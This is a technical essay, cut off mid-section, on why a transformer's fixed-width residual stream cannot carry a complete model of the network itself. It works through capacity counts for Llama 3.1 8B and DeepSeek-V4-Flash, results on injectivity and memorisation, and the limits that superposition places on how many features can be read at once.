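# Why a neural network cannot hold a complete model of itself, and which partial self-models it can learn

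## What a complete self-model would be, and the argument that a network cannot have one

A self-model is something inside a system that carries information about that system, and that the system uses as information about itself. People have self-models, such as a sense of where their limbs are or a rough idea of what they can remember. Machine-learning researchers now ask which self-models are possible in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. One claim is that a transformer's self-model can never be complete, because a transformer passes information between its layers through a vector of fixed size, and that vector is far smaller than the network it would have to describe.

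The claim that a network cannot hold a complete model of itself rests partly on a counting argument. The rest depends on what the self-model is about, how much it has to preserve, and what counts as a self-model at all. The last question matters because a network can describe itself correctly without inspecting itself. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model may correctly say it is a transformer only because it was trained to.

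### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $m$ numbers, which is the start of the token's residual stream. The number $m$, called the width, may be in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

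The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is that layer's computation. The final state is therefore a running sum: the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel, because all the layers communicate through it.

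A layer usually has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. An attention head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, often through a slice of only 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP neuron works on one token's vector at a time, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. During text generation, the software also stores each earlier token's keys and values, which the attention heads read. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that these keys and values are exact functions of the residual stream, except that sliding-window layers also need some position information.

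The weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A forward pass is a single run of the network, from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token.

Each part of the network is also limited in what it can read. A head in layer 5 can read earlier tokens' streams only as they were on entering layer 5. It cannot read what layer 40 computed for those tokens, even when that result already exists. The blog post *information flow in transformers* attributes this restriction to training, where it lets the network process all the tokens of a text in parallel. The network can therefore contain a fact about itself that is unavailable to the component that would need it.

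### What the self-model is about

A self-model could describe the network's weights, its activations during one forward pass, or its behaviour, meaning the function from inputs to outputs. Definitions in the literature split roughly this way. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines introspection using the model's parameters $\theta$ and its policy $\pi(a|s)$, the probability that it produces token $a$ after text $s$. A model has policy introspection if it can directly and accurately compute some property $f(\pi(a|s), s)$ of its behaviour. It has mechanistic introspection if it can compute some $f(\theta, \pi(a|s), s)$, which includes properties of its parameters, activations and circuits.

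That second definition combines weights and activations, but it is useful to separate them here because weights stay the same for every input, while activations change with each token. A question about activations can also be very small, with a single number as its answer. For example, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tunes models to complete a sentence with the activation of one named neuron at one named token.

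A network's weights and input determine its activations, which determine its output. Anyone with a complete description of the weights and the ability to run the computation could therefore work out the activations and output for any input. But even a perfect account of the network's behaviour would not determine its weights. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the network's behaviour, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the same account.

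### What "complete" requires

The most demanding standard for a complete self-model is an explicit list of every weight. A network cannot produce this list in a single output because, as *Neural Network Quine* (2018) points out, a final layer with $A$ inputs and $B$ outputs already contains $AB$ weights, which is more than the $B$ values it can output whenever $A$ exceeds one. The network in that paper returns one weight per query instead.

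A weaker standard, recovery, requires only that some decoder could compute every number from the self-model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much weaker this is. It proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts produce different final vectors at the last token, so that vector determines the prompt. A transformer with smooth components is a real-analytic function of its weights, so for any given pair of prompts the distance between the two vectors is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. Random initialisation avoids a set of measure zero with probability one, and the paper shows that gradient descent does not lead into it. The paper also reports no collisions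 in billions of comparisons on six language models.

The last vector thus identifies the prompt. Anyone who also has the weights can rerun the prompt and recover every activation. One vector of width $m$ is therefore a complete record, by the recovery standard, of the activations of its own forward pass, however many there are.

This is a real exception to the claim that the channel is too small, but it depends on strong assumptions. The theorem treats coordinates as real numbers of unlimited precision and leaves out quantization, the rounding of numbers to a few bits. If each coordinate has $b$ bits, the vector can take at most $2^{bm}$ values, while a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ prompts of length $T$. Once $T \log_2 V$ exceeds $bm$, some prompts must share a vector. Decoding is also hard. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vectors at all token positions, and they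 leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future research. A follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), also places the difficulty in efficiently computing the single right answer. The decoder is also outside the network and has a copy of the weights. The theorem gives no reason to think that a later layer of the same network could do the decoding.

Under the third standard, a self-model only has to predict the network's behaviour correctly, whether or not it describes the internals. This standard needs a rule against cheating, because a system can always "predict" its output by producing it. Naphade and colleagues do not let their models reason step by step before answering, so that a model cannot simulate its own response and then report the result.

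### Being in a state and representing it

A network contains all its activations, and they act on one another, but this does not by itself give the network a complete self-model.

A man who has slept badly may snap at his children because he is tired, without noticing that he is tired. If he does notice, he has a second state, which is about the tiredness and lets him do things that the tiredness alone did not, such as apologise or go to bed early. Only this second state is part of a self-model.

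The same difference applies to a transformer. An active neuron influences later layers whether or not anything in the network represents the fact that the neuron is active. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of an experimenter who stimulates neurons that push a model toward the word "love" and then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "I am thinking about" is a natural way to begin and the stimulation then makes "love" the next word. The paper counts a report as introspective awareness only if an internal representation of the state itself, something like "a thought about love", exists before or during the report. The paper acknowledges that its experiments offer only indirect evidence for such representations.

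Several studies found that a model explains its own internals better than other models do, and took this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a system can use information about itself that an outside observer cannot get. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model's forward pass already runs in its own representational space, while a second model must first align its space with the other's. On this reading, the advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The objection seems right, but a model might still use the same advantage to build a self-model.

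This matters for the argument about size because a representation takes up room. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls self-detection models, introspection is a causal process that detects a mental state. If a network introspects this way, it needs room for both the detected state and the result of the detection, and the result has to pass through the channel to be useful.

### The argument

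1. A self-model that the network can use has to pass through a channel of finite capacity.
2. The state that a complete self-model would describe contains more information than the channel can carry.
3. The channel also has to carry what the network needs for its task.
4. Therefore any self-model in the channel is selective and lossy: it leaves out some facts about the network, and no decoder can restore them from the self-model alone.

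Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the conclusion. If there are more states than available descriptions, two different states must share a description, and a system that has only the description cannot tell which of the two it is in. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proves a version of this for any physical system with finite capacity to preserve information, and adds that such a system cannot fully predict its own future, since the two states may develop differently. This general argument applies to brains as much as to transformers, and it doesn't show how much a self-model loses or which facts are missing. Premise 3 makes the loss greater than size alone would imply.

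Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the most similar published argument about weights in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They find no established evidence that deployed language models have access to their own weights, which are orders of magnitude larger than the context window, the text that a model can process at once. This involves two obstacles, capacity and access, and the numbered argument covers only capacity. Access is a problem because weights act on the residual stream without appearing in it, so a network might have room for a fact about its weights but no way to get it.

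Premise 1 seems indisputable, but its force depends on which channel it refers to. A single vector has width $m$, but attention also gives each token access to the streams of all earlier tokens. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) conjecture that the usable capacity between streams is still small. Their model of a transformer lets only a limited number of bits of processed information, plus a limited number of directly readable tokens, pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. As the model predicts, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini failed on fairly small instances of problems that need more than this, such as deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. Schnabel and colleagues also proved that step-by-step written reasoning removes the barrier in principle. With two bits and three tokens per step, their idealised machine can solve any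 decidable problem, given enough steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which builds on this work, places the limit within a single token-generation step. A network that writes about itself at length can spread a description over many steps, so premise 1 applies most strongly within a single forward pass.

Premise 2 is the part of the argument most open to attack. It requires the state to contain a lot of information, but a long list of numbers may have a short description. Zhang and colleagues say that an adequate self-description need not be a literal, uncompressed copy of every weight. Learning a self-model may also change how much information the state contains. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) found that networks trained to predict their own internal states as an extra task became simpler by two measures, one of them a narrower spread of weights, mostly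 with no change or a slight drop in accuracy. These networks were still far from simple enough to fit inside their own channels, but we cannot assume the state stays fixed while a network learns to describe it.

Premise 3 is less well supported than its plausibility suggests. Elhage and colleagues expect stream capacity to be "in very high demand", and they saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information that other layers wrote, which would make sense if space were short. But those components may delete information for other reasons.

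Different kinds of evidence therefore apply to different steps of the argument. Counts of weights, activations and stream dimensions test the crudest versions of premises 1 and 2. Theorems about superposition, the packing of more features than dimensions into overlapping directions, establish how much a channel of a given width can carry. Proofs that a part cannot hold the state of the whole make the step from premises 1 and 2 to the conclusion more precise, while experiments on small networks show how far a network can compress itself and how much this worsens its performance on its main task. The theory of lossy summaries assumes the conclusion and addresses what a limited self-model should keep, and measurements on language models show what they do keep. Two lines of work do not rely on the premises. Diagonal arguments rule out certain kinds of complete self-prediction even for a system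 with an unlimited channel. Quines, programs that output their own full source code, refute the careless version of the argument, which claims that no part of a system could ever describe the whole.

Whether the argument holds can also depend on what is being modelled and which standard the model must meet. The argument is about as safe as arguments of this kind get for an explicit listing of the weights inside one forward pass. It fails for the activations of that pass under the recovery standard with exact arithmetic. Behaviour is harder to judge. On the current input, the last vector determines the probabilities of the next token, so nothing is missing. A full table of responses to all possible inputs would be far larger than the weights, but a short rule might still predict most of what the network does, and counting dimensions cannot show in advance how good such a rule could be.

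## The size of a transformer's state compared with the width of its residual stream

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose weights Meta published in July 2024, is a convenient example for calculating the size of a transformer's state. It is old by the standards of 2026, but its layout is simple and several of the experiments below used it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the family, lists the model as having 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096, 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values.

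### The count for Llama 3.1 8B

For each token, Llama computes values for 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), which is 112 times the width of the residual stream. This count is slightly conservative because it includes only each neuron's final value, not the two numbers Llama multiplies to get it.

The stored keys and values are a smaller multiple of the residual stream's width. For each token, each of the 32 layers stores 8 sets, each with a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers. The network therefore stores 32 × 8 × 2 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or 16 times the width.

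Most of the weights are in the MLPs. Each layer has three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, which together contain about 176 million weights, and its attention matrices add 42 million. The 32 layers contain 6.98 billion weights in total. The two tables that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into token scores bring the total to about 8.03 billion.

The sample code on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card loads the model with 16 bits per number. At that precision, one residual vector holds at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits (the number of stored keys and values is also 65,536, by coincidence). The weights take up about 128 billion bits, roughly two million times as much.

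Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer with four neurons per stream dimension in each layer. The layers before that point have 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions, as do the layers after it, and information can pass from the earlier layers to the later ones only through the stream. At the midpoint of Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is 56 on each side.

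Llama 3.1 8B accepts about 128,000 tokens of text and stores 65,536 numbers, as keys and values, for each token. A text of the full length therefore leaves 128,000 × 65,536 = 8.4 billion stored numbers, slightly more than the network has weights. By raw count, a transformer's working memory can be as large as the transformer itself, so the mismatch in size concerns what a single vector can hold.

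An attention layer reads that memory by giving a weight to every earlier token, but it passes only a vector of fixed width $d$ to the current token. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) shows that with more than $d + 1$ tokens, some different weightings must produce the same vector. It concludes that keeping all weightings of a million tokens distinct would take a width of about a million.

### A model from 2026

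In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 43 layers, a width of 4,096 and 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion are used for each token. Each layer has 257 experts of 2,048 neurons each and uses 7 of them per token. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), an analysis of the published weights, finds an expert block in every layer, so the model has 22.6 million neurons in total and uses 616,448 of them for each token.

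DeepSeek also enlarged the state passed between layers. The model keeps four residual streams per token, and each layer combines them to form its input, then updates them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on the model's successor, writes the streams as an array of $n$ streams by $d$ dimensions. The token's state between layers is therefore 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers, as many as in the largest Llama 3 model.

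| Model | Numbers in one token's stream | MLP neurons | Neurons per stream number | Weights per stream number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 458,752 | 112 | 2.0 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 2.3 million | 280 | 8.5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 6.7 million | 410 | 25 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all experts | 16,384 | 22.6 million | 1,381 | 17 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, active experts | 16,384 | 616,448 | 38 | 0.8 million |

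The fourfold stream helps, because without it the active neurons would outnumber the stream's dimensions by 150 to 1. But making a transformer wider does not close the gap between its stream and its weights. A weight matrix connects one wide vector to another, so the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width. In the two smaller Llama models, each layer has about $13m^2$ weights. Across $L$ layers, that is about $13mL$ weights per stream dimension, and this ratio doubles when the width doubles. A wider network of this design therefore has more room for a self-model, but the number of weights to describe grows faster than that room.

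### Why precision matters as much as width

A count of numbers limits information only if each number has limited precision. Suppose that every residual vector has length at most $R$, and that a later layer can tell two vectors apart only if they are at least $\delta$ apart. Let $N$ be the number of vectors that it can tell apart. Then

$$\log_2 N \le m \log_2\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right).$$

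The proof compares volumes. Draw a ball of radius $\delta/2$ around each of the $N$ vectors. The balls do not overlap, since their centres are at least $\delta$ apart, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $R + \delta/2$. In $m$ dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the $m$-th power of its radius, so at most

$$\left(\frac{R + \delta/2}{\delta/2}\right)^m = \left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right)^m$$

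small balls fit. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

If $2R/\delta$ is 15, each dimension contributes at most 4 bits, and a vector of width 4,096 carries at most 16,384 bits. Doubling the width doubles this bound, while halving $\delta$ adds nearly one bit per dimension once $\delta$ is small. Increasing precision is therefore a much less efficient way to add capacity, but the bound still goes to infinity as $\delta$ goes to zero, even when $m$ is 1. A single real number with unlimited digits could encode a library. For this reason, *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a theory of what sequence models can remember, rules out such numbers by axiom.

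A library can be stored in one number because it is a string of separate symbols. For quantities that vary continuously, however, a theorem of topology called invariance of domain implies that no continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one keeps all points distinct. A self-model that summarises 8 billion adjustable weights in 4,096 numbers, and changes smoothly as the weights change, must therefore give the same summary to some different networks, even if the arithmetic is exact. The theorem doesn't apply to prompts, because they consist of tokens and there are only finitely many prompts of a given length.

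In practice, 16 bits per dimension is a generous estimate. The bfloat16 format uses 8 bits for a number's scale and 7 for its digits, so it has 128 values between 1 and 2, and most of its 65,536 patterns represent extremely large or extremely small numbers. If the magnitudes of a residual vector's coordinates stayed within a range of eight doublings, each coordinate would carry 11 bits, and the vector would hold about 45,000.

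### The activity has a short description

The 458,752 neuron values need not contain 458,752 independent facts, because the weights and the tokens together determine them all. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one token takes about 17 bits. The neuron values for that token take up 7.3 million bits at 16 bits each, but someone who has the weights and the earlier text needs only those 17 bits to reproduce them. The 8.4 billion keys and values of a full context can likewise be reproduced from the weights and about 2.2 million bits of tokens.

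I think the objection succeeds against any argument that rests only on comparing the number of neurons with the width. The pigeonhole limit on the length of the text still holds. Once a text can take more bits than the vector has, some texts must share a vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happens at about 3,860 tokens (65,536 bits divided by 17 bits per token). *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) applies the same reasoning to recurrent models, which carry their entire past in a state of fixed size, and infers a limit on how accurately they can retrieve details from long texts.

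For texts under 3,860 tokens, the count shows only that their vectors could all differ, not that they do. Beyond that length some texts must share a vector, but those texts may all be gibberish, since nearly every possible string of tokens is. If a good compression scheme encodes ordinary prose in about 4 bits per token, a vector of this size has enough codes for typical passages of up to about 16,000 tokens, which is an eighth of the length Llama 3.1 8B accepts.

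After a collision in the last vector, the network can still retrieve information about the text from the earlier tokens' keys and values, which remain in memory. It loses only the ability to have all of that information in a single vector.

### What rounding does to the injectivity theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts get different last vectors when computed with exact real numbers. How much of this result still holds after rounding is an open question.

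Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts drawn from web text, code and Wikipedia, counting two prompts as colliding if they were less than one millionth apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They also rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits and still found no collisions. But rounding the weights does not directly limit how many values the residual vector can take, so this does not test the counting bound.

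*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) probes this by rounding the activations of several Llama 3 and Qwen models. It found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits a modest number of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers.

The prompts must have collided because their vectors lie close together in a small part of the space, where coarse rounding merges neighbours. A shortage of possible values can't explain the collisions, since even at 4 bits a vector of width 4,096 has $2^{16,384}$ possible values, far more than the number of prompts in any sample. The nominal bound assumes that a network spreads its states evenly over every value the vector can take, and the collisions are some evidence that trained networks don't.

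Longer texts may make the crowding worse. Von Strauss divided the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ, and found that for the hardest pairs this ratio shrinks as the text gets longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance rises over short lengths and then levels off. The two results are compatible, because dividing a steady distance by more differing tokens gives a smaller ratio.

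The proof that training preserves distinctness also leaves out some common training practices. Von Strauss notes that it assumes smooth updates in exact arithmetic, which excludes methods such as gradient clipping and low-precision updates. The theorem is better read as showing that the architecture does not force different prompts to share a representation. Whether a particular network with rounded arithmetic keeps them distinct is an empirical question.

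### Nominal and usable capacity

One vector can hold at most 65,536 bits, and a network may be able to use far less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven quantities called "capacity". How much a layer can read back depends on its decoding method and on the error it tolerates, and the theory of sparse codes makes this dependence precise.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much text a single vector can hold in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a language model, placed one trainable vector in front of its input, and adjusted that vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to reproduce a text of 1,568 tokens.

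At 17 bits per token, that would be about 26,600 bits, or 40% of the nominal limit. But the model can predict much of an ordinary text without the vector, which only has to supply the rest. At an assumed 4 bits per token, the vector supplied about 6,300 bits, a tenth of the limit. Kuratov and colleagues found that the maximum depends on how unpredictable the text is to the model, not on its length as such, which supports the second way of counting.

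This vector was an input, and the optimiser could take any number of steps on each text. A network that writes a self-model has to compute the vector in one pass. Trained encoders also compute their vectors in one pass, and according to Kuratov and colleagues, they usually compress no more than about ten tokens into each vector. So writing a dense vector seems harder than reading one, and a network with a self-model has to do both.

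The usable amount may be smaller still between token positions. In the bounded-bandwidth model of *Lost in Transmission*, deciding whether a string of $n$ bits has more ones than zeros requires processing a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of $n$. Sending $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ bits is enough, because they can encode the count of ones in the earlier part of the text. A string of 200 bits needs only 8. Yet the paper reports that at length 200, even large models answering without written reasoning did no better than guessing on the hard problems it plotted.

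The same pattern appeared in everyday material. Models could find the one negative hotel review among positive ones, which takes a single lookup, but they were much worse at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive.

Eight bits is far below the nominal 65,536, but I would not take it as a measurement of the channel's capacity. A model can fail to pass on a count because it never learned to compute it, however much room the channel has. Schnabel and colleagues say they do not know the root cause of the limit, and they suggest low bandwidth might help a model generalise. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning model o3 did very well on the same problems, though it often used thousands of tokens of reasoning.

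Still, the result bears on self-models in a way that the large counts do not. Whether a given neuron was active on most of the tokens in a text is a majority question about the network's own activity. The answer is one bit, which fits in any vector, but if Schnabel and colleagues' conjecture is right, a network may be unable to compute that bit in a single pass over a long text.

### Weights, activations and behaviour

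The short-description objection has to take a different form for the weights. The tokens were a short code for the activations only because the decoder already had the weights, and a decoder for the weights cannot be given them in advance. (A network that reads out its own weights piece by piece avoids this problem by using the weights themselves as the store.) The best candidate for a short code is the training recipe, which consists of the program, the random seed and the data, but it is short only if the decoder already has the data. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which at 17 bits each take up about 2,000 times as many bits as the weights.

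Memorisation experiments show that weights can hold a great deal of incompressible information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the bits in each weight stored nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a lower figure of 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge that a model can retrieve when asked.

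These figures set a lower bound on the size of a description. If a network has memorised $N$ random bits, anyone who rebuilds the network from a description also recovers those bits. No code shortens random bits on average, so the description must have about $N$ bits or more. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits, enough to fill 440,000 residual vectors. The factor of two million falls to 440,000, or to about 240,000 at 2 bits per weight, and the conclusion for a complete model of the weights hardly changes. The bound is exact only for networks trained on random data. The weights of a model trained on ordinary text may compress further, and nobody knows by how much.

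A full context window is also too small to hold the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. At 17 bits per token, writing them out would take about 59,000 windows of 128,000 tokens, or about 13,000 if the weights are counted at the memorisation rate.

The residual stream vector is too small to hold a list of the activations, but in principle it could hold a code from which they can be recomputed. Listing even one bit per neuron for a single token, to record only whether each neuron is active, would take seven times the vector's capacity. A code would fit for texts of up to about 3,860 tokens, but to find out whether neuron 9,000 in layer 12 was active, a layer would have to rerun the first twelve layers. The capacity count doesn't show which activations a network could recover from the code, because that depends on how much computation the network can do.

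A complete account of a model's behaviour over all possible inputs has the same minimum size as an account of its weights. Morris and colleagues measured memorisation by the probabilities that a model gives to the memorised strings, which are part of its behaviour. An exact account of everything such a model would output therefore contains the memorised bits too, and cannot fit in one vector or one context window. But nearly all of that information is detail about particular strings. Recording whether the model will refuse a request, or whether its answer to a sum is likely to be right, takes only a few bits for each question, and the count leaves room for thousands of such facts.

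## What superposition adds to a fixed width, and what it does not

A residual stream of width 4,096 can represent far more than 4,096 features, because the directions that represent features do not have to be at right angles to one another. This arrangement is called superposition. When features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, so a layer that reads one feature also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps it. This error is called interference. A network might use superposition to keep millions of features about itself, such as "this answer came from memory", in the same stream it uses to predict text. How well this works depends mostly on how many features are active at the same time.

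### Three features in a plane

Draw three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, and let each be the direction of one feature. If the features have values $f_1, f_2, f_3$, none of them negative, the network represents all three as a single vector with two coordinates:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3.$$

A later layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of $h$ with that feature's arrow and replacing a negative result with zero (ReLU). The inner product of any two different arrows is $-1/2$.

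Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with value $t$. The three inner products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and ReLU turns them into $t$, 0 and 0. So the layer recovers the feature exactly, at any strength, even though the plane has only two dimensions for three features.

If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the layer finds the right features but at half their strength. A better decoder could recover the full values, because each point in the plane is a sum of at most two of the arrows in only one way. But if all three features are active with the same value, the arrows cancel and $h$ is zero, which is also the vector for no active features. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can separate these two cases. If the three features recorded whether three attention heads were active, a later layer could not distinguish a network with all three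 heads active from one with none active.

Superposition therefore relies on interfering features rarely being active together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that point in opposite directions along a line, each active independently with probability $p$. The ReLU readings are wrong only when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$, and the expected squared error over both features is $2p^2$. A network that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would have an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing the line makes the error 50 times smaller at $p = 1\%$, but larger when $p$ is above $50\%$.

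*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised the idea, found a similar tradeoff in small trained networks. When features were sparse, the networks packed them into shared dimensions, often with their directions arranged as opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons. Features that mattered little to the training objective got no direction.

### How many directions fit

In high dimensions, overlaps can be much smaller than one half. The Welch bound gives the least overlap that any arrangement can achieve. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair has an overlap of at least

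$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

To prove the bound, we put all the inner products in a $d \times d$ table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least $d^2/m$, its value when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least $d^2/m - d$ for the squares of the other $d(d-1)$ entries. The largest square is at least their average, and the square root of that average gives the bound. For three directions in a plane the bound is exactly 1/2, so the 120° arrangement is the best one. For a million directions at width 4,096 it is 0.0156, or about 1/64.

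Random directions come reasonably close to this. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) set each coordinate of each direction to plus or minus $1/\sqrt{m}$ by a coin toss. A standard inequality for sums of coin tosses shows that two such directions overlap by more than $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $d^2/2$ pairs among $d$ directions, so some choice of signs keeps every overlap below $\mu$ if $d$ is at most $e^{m\mu^2/4}$.

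The number of directions grows exponentially with the width and depends strongly on how much overlap the network tolerates. At width 4,096, this formula allows about 28,000 directions with an overlap of 0.1 and about 10 billion with an overlap of 0.15. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, mention that researchers had extracted about 12 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Even that many features would not come close to using up the available directions.

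This result shows only that pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal. But a network has to read features out of sums of many directions, where small overlaps add up.

### How many features can be active at once

Suppose a network has a million features with random directions at width 4,096, and that $k$ of them are active with value 1. A layer reads an inactive feature by taking the inner product of that feature's direction with the activation vector. Each active feature adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ to the reading, with a random sign. The errors partly cancel, so their total is typically about $\sqrt{k}/64$ in size. This is 0.16 for $k = 100$ and 0.49 for $k = 1{,}000$, compared with a reading of about 1 for an active feature.

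If the layer treats a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds one half, the false alarm rate can be calculated from the normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the million features are active, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets.

| Active features | Typical interference | False alarms among a million features | Bits to name the active set |
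|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 580 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 1,470 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 55,000 | 5,090 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 156,000 | 11,400 |

At $k = 100$, a reading of one chosen feature is wrong less than one time in a thousand, but reading out the whole list would give about 690 false entries along with the 100 true ones. At $k = 1{,}000$, even a single reading is unreliable.

The vector runs out of bits much more slowly. Identifying 100 active features takes 1,470 bits, about 2% of the vector's nominal 65,536. The vector still contains the information, but the simple method of extracting it fails.

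Garg and colleagues proved that the width needed depends heavily on the decoder. They required one fixed linear readout to recover all $d$ features to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every input with at most $k$ active features and values between $-1$ and 1. For a fixed error, a width on the order of $k^2 \log d$ is enough, because if no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, the interference from $k$ active features cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. Random directions can keep their overlaps this small at width $4k^2 \ln d/\varepsilon^2$.

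They also proved that no linear scheme does much better, even one that reads a feature along a different direction from the one used to write it. The proof uses a table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to each feature. This table has rank at most $m$ and entries near 1 on its diagonal, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that its other entries cannot all be small. The same is true of the smaller table for any large enough group of features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes. If the width is too small, a theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least $2k$ others that each change its reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of those change it in the same direction, so an input that activates these $k$ features produces an error above $\varepsilon$. The required width is therefore on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$, which nearly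 matches the construction. Adding a bias and a function such as ReLU to the readout does not change this order of growth when the task is to tell active features from inactive ones.

These guarantees cover the worst combination of active features, so they are much stricter than the averages in the table. At width 4,096, with an error of one half, random directions guarantee correct readings of a million features only if no more than four are active. For a trillion features, a million times as many, the limit drops to three.

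Sparse optimisation is a more powerful decoder than a linear readout. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that would produce the observed vector. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that this method exactly recovers every input with $k$ active features at a width on the order of $k \log(d/k)$, provided the feature directions are suitable. Ten times as many active features then need roughly ten times the width, compared with about a hundred times for a linear readout. Random directions are suitable with high probability, but the three arrows in the plane are not if all three features may be active at once.

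A transformer layer cannot run such a search in one step. It applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it is much closer to the linear case. Several layers might approximate the search, but the network would have to use those layers for it. Garg and colleagues leave decoders with two layers to future work. For self-models, this means that an outside researcher with an optimiser may be able to read more from a residual vector than the network's own next layer can.

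Superposition enlarges the set of facts about itself that a network can represent, but it does little to increase how many it can represent at once. Raising the number of possible features from a million to a billion adds only about 10 bits for each active feature, but raising the number of active features from 100 to 1,000 makes the readings useless.

### Representing a feature and computing it

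The results so far assume that the stream already contains the features. Features about the network itself are not in the input text, so some layer has to compute them. For example, a monitoring feature might be active when one attention head is copying a name and another head is attending to a different name. This feature is the AND of two features that the stream already represents.

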